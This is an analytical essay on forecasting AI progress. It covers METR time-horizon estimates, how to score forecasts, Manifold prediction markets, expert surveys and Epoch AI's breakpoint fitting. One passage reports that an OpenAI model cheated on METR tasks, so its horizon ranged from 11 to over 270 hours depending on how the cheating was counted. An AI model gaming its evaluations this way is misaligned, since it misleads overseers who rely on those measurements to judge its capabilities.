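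Combining many benchmarks can help. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. Their method usually detected it within two to three months. This seems much better than the results in the table, but the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance only to 40%. Ho and colleagues recommended using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. On real data, the method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just under their threshold of 2.

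People can also find a slowdown in the same few points. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. By November 2026 no slowdown had appeared.

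### Whether to score a withdrawn forecast

It is hard to decide how to score Ruthenis's prediction, because Ruthenis later corrected it. The case for ignoring it is that people should be free to correct themselves. If every hasty comment counted permanently, forecasters would have a reason to defend their mistakes or to say nothing until the answer was obvious. Ruthenis also left the original argument visible below the correction.

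But if withdrawn forecasts didn't count, forecasters could announce many dramatic breaks, retract the ones that soon looked bad, and be judged only on the rest. Readers may also have acted on a forecast before the forecaster withdrew it.

A reasonable compromise is to weight each forecast's score by how long the forecast stood. If someone gives a 70% chance of a break within a year, lowers it to 30% after three days, and no break occurs, their average Brier score over the year is 0.093, barely worse than the 0.090 for saying 30% from the start. If a break does occur, their average is 0.487, so they get almost no credit for the three days at 70%. Averaging therefore adds little penalty for a forecast that is quickly corrected, but it also stops people from later claiming credit for a view they abandoned.

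The reason for the withdrawal matters too. If a forecaster changes their mind because a new model comes out, the old forecast may have been reasonable given what they knew. Ruthenis instead changed position after refitting the same data, much as Christiano had after looking through old Olympiad exams. This kind of change suggests that the first forecast was premature, which is relevant to how much to trust the forecaster's next quick reaction.

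The average would be hard to calculate for Ruthenis, who gave no probability in either version. The original suspicion that the seven-month line would fail was also right, since later horizons rose far above it. Ruthenis would get no credit for that if only the final position were scored, but scoring only the first would reward a conclusion drawn from comparing two noisy measurements.

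## Forecasts of time horizons made in early 2026

Unlike Ruthenis, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, attached probabilities to her forecast. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Seven weeks later she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. METR's November results, at about 40 hours, fell between her two forecasts.

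### How Cotra built the forecast

The longest horizon in January was that of Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours. Cotra remembered METR's long-run trend as two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because the pace might have picked up recently. In March she worked out what she would have got from more exact doubling times:

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
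|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours |
| 118 days | From 2024 | 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

Her 80th percentile was below both of the faster extrapolations, so she gave less than a 20% chance that time horizons would grow as much as the recent pace implied, even though she took that pace seriously. She also counted from the start of January instead of 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Counting from the release raises the three extrapolations to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

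Cotra concluded that she should have forecast the next year using the trend over the previous year instead of the previous seven. Hilton had proposed the same rule after GPT-5 came out.

### The revision in March

METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, on 20 February. It lowered the estimate to about 12 hours on 3 March after correcting the modelling mistake. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A steady path to Cotra's median would have put the best model at less than 7 hours by then.

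Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and put more weight on the long tasks, four of which Opus 4.6 had solved in all six attempts. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

Cotra's new guess of over 100 hours is close to what the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 gives if it doubles every 3.5 months until the end of the year. Any error in the starting estimate carries through to the result, and 12 hours may have been too high. In a March note for METR, Alexander Barry found that the model's horizon fell by 40%, to about 7 hours, when he left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Starting from 7 hours, the same extrapolation gives about 60 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists two other leading models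 from the same period, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours and GPT-5.4 at 5.7. Both were close to the path Cotra had predicted in January.

Cotra also doubted that time horizons would still mean much once they reached several weeks. A team can divide a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time, but debugging a failing test is a job for one person. Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This is about the same as one person's working time for short tasks, but much less for large projects. If Cunningham is right, an AI that improves steadily at harder tasks will have a horizon that grows superexponentially when METR measures it in one person's working time. This resembles Kokotajlo's argument that very long tasks require few new skills.

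In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In March, 10% seemed about right to her again, even though her forecast for time horizons was now much higher. She still thought AI lacked the research judgment and creativity that full automation would require.

### An estimate from other benchmarks

In February, a contributor to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tried to predict METR's results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. The forecaster began with the ECI's statistical model and added four benchmarks, because the new models had taken few of the older ones. Fitting the model to ten difficult benchmarks gave each AI a capability score $\theta$. A regression then converted the scores into time horizons:

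$$\log h = \alpha + \kappa\theta$$

The forecaster estimated $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ from only eight models released in 2025 that METR had already measured, giving more weight to the stronger ones. All eight had horizons below about 7 hours, so the forecaster had to extend the line beyond the data to estimate horizons for the new models.

The forecaster had also polled Twitter followers, whose average guesses were 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7.9 for Opus 4.6. The regression gave a similar figure for GPT-5.3-Codex but a much higher one for Opus 4.6, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles for which GPT-5.3-Codex had no score. GPT-5.3-Codex led 65% to 63% on the only benchmark that both had taken. The forecaster suspected that companies publish the scores that make their models look good, and lowered the estimates to 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex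 and 8.7 for Opus 4.6.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks. Its scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. In the new fit, GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model's scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of both, with a fitted horizon of 11 hours. Its predecessor's measured horizon had been 18.5% below the fitted one. The forecaster expected a similar or somewhat smaller shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would put its measured horizon at 9 to 11 hours.

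The estimate of 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 was 40% below METR's first figure and 28% below the corrected one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which METR added in April, the fitted 11 hours was 72% above METR's figure. The new fit also wrongly ranked two models above Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by then. But METR's intervals include both the 8.7-hour and 11-hour estimates. If METR had left out its public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been too high instead of too low.

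This kind of conversion became more common later in the year, when METR could not measure the strongest models directly. In November, Naam discussed an ECI-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80% horizon. According to Metavert, 80% horizons in 2026 were roughly a quarter to a tenth as long as 50% horizons, so the estimate implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. METR's own November results suggest a 50% horizon less than half as long.

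### Scoring a forecast against an uncertain measurement

Suppose the EA Forum forecaster and the Twitter poll had each given a standard deviation of 0.3 natural-log units, a factor of 1.35 either way, for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If the horizon was exactly 12 hours, the forecaster's 8.7 hours would get 0.57 bits more credit than the poll's 7.9. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could easily have been closer to 7.9.

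To allow for this, a scorer can ask how probable each forecast made METR's reading $y$, instead of treating the reading as the truth. The calculation averages over every true horizon $h$ that the model might have had:

$$P(y) = \int f(h)\,L(y \mid h)\,dh$$

Here $f(h)$ is the forecast and $L(y \mid h)$ is the chance that METR would report $y$ if the true horizon were $h$. If both are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations $s$ and $\tau$, the result is a wider bell curve with variance $s^2+\tau^2$. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.64. With this uncertainty included, the forecast of 8.7 hours scores only 0.10 bits more than the poll, so METR's result hardly distinguishes them.

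The same method works for Cotra's forecast once her three percentiles become a full curve. In a bell curve, the 20th and 80th percentiles are each 0.84 standard deviations from the median, so

$$s = \frac{\ln(40/15)}{2 \times 0.84} \approx 0.58$$

A lognormal curve with this spread and a median of 24 hours has a 20th percentile of 14.7 hours and an 80th of 39, which fits Cotra's three percentiles well. It gives less than a 1% chance to a horizon over 100 hours, which was her guess in March. But that probability depends on the shape of the tail, which her percentiles do not determine.

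Two natural rivals are forecasters who use the 16-hour and 54-hour extrapolations as their medians, with the same spread. Cotra's credit in bits would be:

| Longest reported horizon | Over the 16-hour forecast | With measurement error | Over the 54-hour forecast | With measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −0.8 | −0.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 24 hours | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 40 hours | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
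| 100 hours | 2.6 | 1.2 | −3.6 | −1.6 |

*(A negative number means that the rival earns the credit.)*

Adjusting for measurement error as large as that for Opus 4.6 reduces all credit by 55%. Whether to make this adjustment depends on what the forecaster was predicting. Cotra predicted the figure that METR would report, so her spread should already have covered METR's errors, and the columns without the adjustment apply. But her forecast had a spread of 0.58, less than the 0.64 for a single measurement. Unless she expected METR's new tasks to make its results much more precise, her range was too narrow. Combining the two spreads would have given a 20th percentile of about 12 hours and an 80th percentile of about 50 hours.

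She was also predicting the longest of several measured horizons, which tends to be an overestimate. If five models all had true horizons of 24 hours, and METR's errors were independent and as large as for Opus 4.6, the longest measured horizon would exceed 49 hours half the time. The real effect is smaller because METR tests the models on the same tasks, so its errors are partly correlated.

Treating the error as symmetric is also a simplification. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than 2.3 times the lower end. METR had many tasks shorter than 12 hours and few longer ones, so it could rule out a much lower horizon more easily than a much higher one.

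### Too few long tasks

METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most tasks in its original suite took people eight hours or less. The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, which was originally over 20 hours and which Metavert gives as 10.4 hours on the new suite. Still, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

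When few tasks are near a model's limit, each has a large effect on its horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests. METR's fitted curve therefore put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

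One commenter on the post pointed out that Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, though their overall scores on the suite were about 75% and 70%. A METR employee replied that models' scores have risen at a roughly constant rate on tasks spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time, so the exponential trend doesn't come from the choice of curve. The trend can therefore be real even though a few extra successes move one model's horizon a long way. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the models were released 15 months apart.

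### When a forecast cannot be resolved

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", but its data file gives an estimate of 17.4. If METR had reported nothing higher by the end of the year, the choice between these two descriptions would have decided which forecaster got credit. If the result is scored as exactly 17.4 hours, the forecast with a 16-hour median beats Cotra's by 0.2 bits. If it is treated only as a lower bound, each forecaster should be scored on the probability they gave to anything above 16 hours. That is 76% for Cotra and 52% for the other forecaster, which puts Cotra ahead by 0.55 bits.

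The longest reported horizon is a misleading measure of progress because an organisation that runs out of hard tasks stops reporting new records. A bet on it would then pay the person who expected slow progress, even if progress had been fast. In early October, METR's page still listed Mythos Preview as its latest addition.

In June METR gave three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not regard any of them as robust. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. On the curve fitted to Cotra's forecast, 11 hours is around the 10th percentile, 71 around the 97th, and 270 beyond the 99.99th. Cotra's forecast didn't specify how to treat cheating, and that choice mattered much more here than any difference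 between the doubling times under discussion.

Small changes in method can reverse the outcome of a bet on a threshold. Someone who bet in early February that METR would report a horizon above 14 hours by the end of the month would have won on 28 February but lost by METR's figures three days later. Other defensible choices change the estimates even more. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, while ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Prediction markets on METR's figures have the same problem.

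Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. In early 2026, Greenblatt, writing on Redwood Research's blog, expected 50% horizons of years to decades by December on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. His forecast and Cotra's median of 24 hours could both prove correct, because Cotra was forecasting horizons on METR's suite, which includes less precisely specified tasks. In January Cotra had noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon and that these would somewhat change the mix of tasks, so she was forecasting results on a test that METR had not yet built.

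A saturated test can still settle a forecast if every plausible result lies on one side of it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes such a case, for tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had made a median forecast that horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the tasks later in 2026, so they could only place its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Even a horizon of 8 minutes meant that progress had been much faster than their median forecast.

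### What METR could measure in November 2026

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covered publicly available models and added tasks much longer than the earlier suite's. METR could again estimate the horizons of the best models. Faisal gives these as about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

If a work week means 40 hours, the result is at the 81st percentile of the curve fitted to Cotra's January forecast. Her forecast scores 1.1 bits better than the 16-hour forecast and 0.4 bits worse than the 54-hour one. It ran to the end of the year, so it was still open in early December. If the November figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 52 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what she would have predicted in January by extending the pace of 2025. To reach the 100 hours she guessed in March, the horizon would have to more than double in six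 weeks. Her January median was too low, but her March revision seems to have overshot, at least on METR's measure.

This comparison depends on the accuracy of METR's estimates of how long people take. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimated rather than measured. If the estimates for the longest tasks are wrong by a factor of two, the true horizon could be 20 hours or 80, which are at the 38th and 98th percentiles of Cotra's forecast. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove this error. To remove it, METR would have to pay professionals to work on single tasks for a week or more, and they might not succeed.

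METR's new tests of judgment do not produce a time horizon. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful in the evaluation-design task, but they rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has too few such tasks so far to show how fast models are improving at judgment. Public results may also lag behind the companies' own use of AI. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI was already greatly speeding up progress inside Anthropic.

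## Markets and surveys on the doubling time

Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would report by a certain date. Other people forecast the doubling time itself, which is closer to the question of whether the trend will break. But it is harder to write a rule for resolving such a forecast, because a doubling time has to be calculated from several measurements and there are several ways to do it. Some of these questions went to panels of forecasters and others to traders on Manifold, who bet play money at prices that imply probabilities. In one market the price fell from 84% to 18% within weeks, apparently in large part because the creator finally explained how he would resolve it.

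### A market on slower doubling

In Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, traders bet on whether the doubling time of METR's time horizons would exceed six months for at least four months before 2026. Horizons had been doubling about every four months since late 2024. The market's creator thought they would return to their earlier, slower pace if reasoning models had caused the speed-up, but not if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

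The original question didn't specify a success rate or how to calculate the doubling time. One trader thought the answer was already yes, because growth from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of 6.5 months and more than four months had passed since o3. Another objected that o3 was above the trend, so starting from it made later growth look slow. A third restarted the four-month count whenever a new model doubled a record less than six months old.

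Someone also asked whether the market used 50% or 80% horizons, which can grow at different speeds. According to Manifold's *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon*, the 50% horizon was typically 3 to 5 times the 80% horizon for models from 2024, but nearly 12 times for Claude Opus 4.6. If the ratio rises from 4 to 12, the 50% horizon has doubled about 1.6 more times than the 80% horizon.

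Manifold traders put the chance of a yes at 79% in mid-October and 84% in early November. On 30 November the market's creator apologised for not specifying the maths and chose the 50% horizon. The answer would be yes if four consecutive months passed without the release of a model that doubled the record as it stood six months before that model's release. Traders afterwards put the chance at 18%. Part of the fall may reflect Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November.

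METR's original figures give a clear answer under this rule:

| Model | Released in 2025 | Horizon | Record six months earlier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 min | 40 min (o1) | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 162 min | 94 min (o3) | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 min | 94 min (o3) | 3.1 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both doubled the earlier record and came out 109 days apart, so the answer is no. It would have been yes if Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two weeks later. The first trader's method gives yes on these figures but no on METR's January 2026 revision, which shortened the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 to 4.5 months.

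The clarified rule also treats infrequent releases as slow progress. Suppose companies set a record every five months, and each record is 2.4 times as long as the last. Horizons would then double about every four months, but the market would still resolve to yes.

### Choosing a starting point

In spring 2025 the AI researcher Samuel Albanie created the Manifold market *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* ("SotA" means state of the art). He first measured the doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February. A trader objected that Claude was well above METR's trend line, so Albanie changed the baseline to the line's 24 February value of 40 minutes. For a YES resolution, a model had to reach 80 minutes within 212 days.

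This made the test much easier. Claude already had a horizon of 59 minutes, so the next record only had to be 36% longer. Progress from Claude's level could have slowed to one doubling every 16 months and still met the deadline. Another trader pointed out that if Claude had been far enough above the line, the market would have resolved to yes immediately.

Traders put the probability at 69% at one point, and o3 met the condition in April. The stricter version would also have resolved to yes, since GPT-5 more than doubled Claude's horizon within 164 days.

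Albanie had predicted a sharp rise because he expected AI agents to improve greatly once they could see a software project's old discussions, emails and plans. People who join a project absorb this background, but agents usually don't get to see it. He also expected METR's tasks to depend more on such background as they got longer. He was right about the speed-up, but METR tested o3 on self-contained tasks that need little background, so the result didn't test his explanation.

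While some markets were open, METR also switched to reporting a single horizon for each model. The creator of Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* had asked whether AI would go from completing most 15-to-60-minute tasks to completing most 1-to-4-hour tasks in less than a year. After METR's change, the creator replaced each range with its geometric mean, 30 minutes and 2 hours, and invited objections before resolving the market to yes in September 2025.

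He dated the first threshold to a model with a horizon of 29 minutes, slightly too short by his own rule. He wrote the rule after the fact, but that is less worrying because two reasonable alternatives give the same answer. One starts from o1, a few weeks later. The other uses the top of each range, with o3 passing one hour in April 2025 and Opus 4.5 passing four hours in November.

### Fitting a line to a year of records

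Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. It has a much more exact rule. Each time a model sets a record, the resolver takes every record-setting model released in the 12 months up to that date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. If $t_i$ is a model's release date in days and $y_i$ is the natural logarithm of its horizon, then

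$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{slope}}$$

where the bars denote averages. The last such figure for 2026 decides the question.

METR's original measurements from late 2025 show how much one model can matter:

| Record-setting model | Days after o1's release | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0 | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81 | 59 min |
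| o3 | 132 | 94 min |
| Grok 4 | 216 | 110 min |
| GPT-5 | 245 | 138 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 349 | 162 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 354 | 289 min |

For the first six models, the numerator is 320 and the denominator is about 78,000, so the slope is 0.0041 per day and the doubling time is 169 days, or 5.5 months. Adding Opus 4.5, released five days after the sixth model, shortens the doubling time to 147 days, or 4.8 months.

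The fit is still steadier than a comparison of the first and last models, which some traders used as a shortcut. The shortcut's estimate would have moved from 5.7 months to 4.1. But the fit also depends on which old models are in the window. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 two weeks later, o1 would have dropped out of the window and the fitted doubling time would have been 5.1 months.

The choice of window can matter even more. In early 2026, Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted exponential curves to record-setting models. The doubling time was 124 days with all the data, 100 days with data from 2024 onwards, and 45.5 days with the last six months. A twelve-month window is a compromise between detecting real changes quickly and not reacting to noise.

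When METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, a trader calculated that the survey formula gave a doubling time of 3.7 months on METR's new suite. With the other horizons unchanged, the corrected figure of 12 hours gives about 3.9 months, and 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, gives 2.7 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon had been below GPT-5.2's, which was about 6.6 hours, it would not have counted because it would not have set a record.

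After the Opus 4.6 result, traders' median forecast for the doubling time was between 3.5 and 4 months, and they put the chance of one under 3 months at 18%. One trader had bet heavily on that outcome in January, when its market probability was 7%. Another warned that METR's revision had raised its figures for late 2025, so growth during 2026 starts from a higher level and looks slower.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say on the survey's resolution, and his decisions could add or remove a record. He may include models that METR measures after the end of the year, and he can adjust or exclude scores if a model trained on the test. The terms also exclude runs that cost more than paying a person to do the task.

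### Prices before and after new measurements

Other markets divided the best horizon into ranges. This avoids choosing a formula for the doubling time, though traders still have to work out which range each pace implies. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* did the conversion for them, starting from GPT-5's 2.28 hours:

| Best horizon | Implied doubling time | Sept 2025 | Oct 2025 | Mid-Dec 2025 | Early 2026 |
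|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | Over 9 months | 18% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 7 to 9 months | 12% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 5.3 to 7 months | 22% | 27% | 25% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 4.5 to 5.3 months | 17% | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 3.7 to 4.5 months | 19% | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | Under 3.7 months | 11% | 9% | 4% | 5% |

Between October and mid-December, METR published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was only 17% above GPT-5's, and the combined price of the two slowest ranges rose from 35% to 44%. Traders had treated a noisy result as a sign of slower progress. METR's result for Opus 4.5, published on 19 December, reversed the rise, and by early 2026 the combined price had fallen to 12%.

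Manifold traders were also unprepared for Opus 4.6. In *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, they gave a 57% chance to a best horizon of 6 to 8 hours and 13% to 8 to 16 hours, the correct range. An equal split among the six ranges would have given it 17%. After METR reported a horizon of 14.5 hours, traders raised that range to 92%. METR later corrected the estimate to 12 hours, which is in the same range.

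The August market was harder to resolve. Its rule gave METR two months after August to publish, but METR released its new measurements on 20 November, three weeks too late. The best earlier figure was for Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated 17.4 hours, which falls in the 16-to-24-hour range that traders had given a 16% chance in early 2026, but METR's headline figure was only a lower bound.

Traders knew that METR might stop producing comparable figures. One trader quoted an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Their answers were conditional on METR still reporting a similar measure, which they thought was about 60% likely.

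In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders gave similar chances around the start of February, 71% for 16 hours and 23% for 32 hours. But that market had no rule for cancelling if METR's measure changed. If METR's staff were right, and no figure above 16 hours would appear if comparable measurements ended, the chance of the 16-hour question resolving yes was only 0.60 × 0.68, or 41%.

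In Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, traders gave a 53% chance in February to a horizon above 20 hours. By June they gave it 96%, even though METR had warned about measurements above 16 hours. Their bet depended as much on METR building a harder test as on AI improving. METR's November results put the horizon at around 40 hours, well above the threshold.

### A survey on threefold acceleration

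For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting contests) whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They did not ask about time horizons.

They measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice as much computing as its predecessor, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, counts as a fourfold increase. They defined acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, acceleration would require it to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

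The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Most of the difference between the groups disappeared, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, changed neither group's forecast much, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

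Part of the remaining disagreement may have arisen because participants understood the question's concepts differently. METR found signs of this in their written reasons. Experts generally assumed that threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were divided, so the two groups were imagining different worlds when they forecast the consequences of that acceleration, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probabilities for four such extreme events were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%.

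METR also described the threshold informally as making as much progress each year as in the three years leading up to GPT-5. This version is harder to meet than the formal definition if progress in those three years was faster than the average from 2018 to 2024.

The definition still works when benchmarks are saturated, but nobody can calculate the answer from published data. A hypothetical panel of experts would have to use economic value to judge when two models made with different algorithms are equally capable. METR warned that some of the medians were fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

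The institute also had trouble with wording in its larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the report gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress without explaining that each was the chance that the scenario would best match reality. The institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that respondents might not have been giving probabilities at all.

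### How accurate the panels have been

The best scored evidence comes from AI Digest's survey for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses. Its 421 forecasters were mostly readers of the publication. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey did not ask about time horizons, but it covered five benchmarks related to AI research:

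| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

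Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, so they were almost perfectly calibrated. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. The same people did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion a year, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their intervals contained it.

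OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%, an apparent break in the trend. The panel's median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as a slight overreaction, but forecasters who took the jump seriously were still closer to the result.

A forecaster's beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive did not predict their score. People who expected it by 2030 did slightly worse than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cotra came third. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3. Kokotajlo's worst question was RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland kept his own ranking anonymous because he had chosen the scoring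 method and decided how the questions resolved.

Some results depended on changes to the benchmarks. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven original tasks. On FrontierMath, the starting score of 24% for o3 came from OpenAI. The final result was based on Epoch AI's own tests, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

In 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecast for the longest such horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast therefore implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original trend, but recent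 horizons had been doubling about twice as fast.

The experts' median forecast also had AI reaching an 8-hour horizon in 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

We can't tell from METR's November results how accurate the forecasts for 2026 were without knowing the ratio of the 50% success horizon to the 80% success horizon. If the ratio is 12, close to that of Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.3 hours, and the experts were almost exactly right. If the ratio is 4, as was typical in 2024, the 80% horizon is 10 hours, and the experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of three.

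## The acceleration measured in 2026 and who had predicted it

While forecasters argued over METR's time horizons, AI progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. OpenAI's pretraining data contain a third break, in February 2026. Hardly anyone had predicted any of these breaks with a date, a size and a probability. As late as August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR's figures implied at less than 4%.

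### Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for the 2024 break afterwards, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the models that set a new record on the ECI, which left 17, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint $\tau$:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The index rises by $b$ points a year before the breakpoint $\tau$ and by $b+c$ after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for $\tau$, found the best-fitting lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as steep.

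Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The AIC was 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two. The evidence ratio is $e$ raised to half the difference, $e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5 to 1 in favour of a break. The BIC has a heavier penalty and gave a ratio of 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points at random 2,000 times, two lines beat one on the AIC 90% of the time and on the BIC about 80%.

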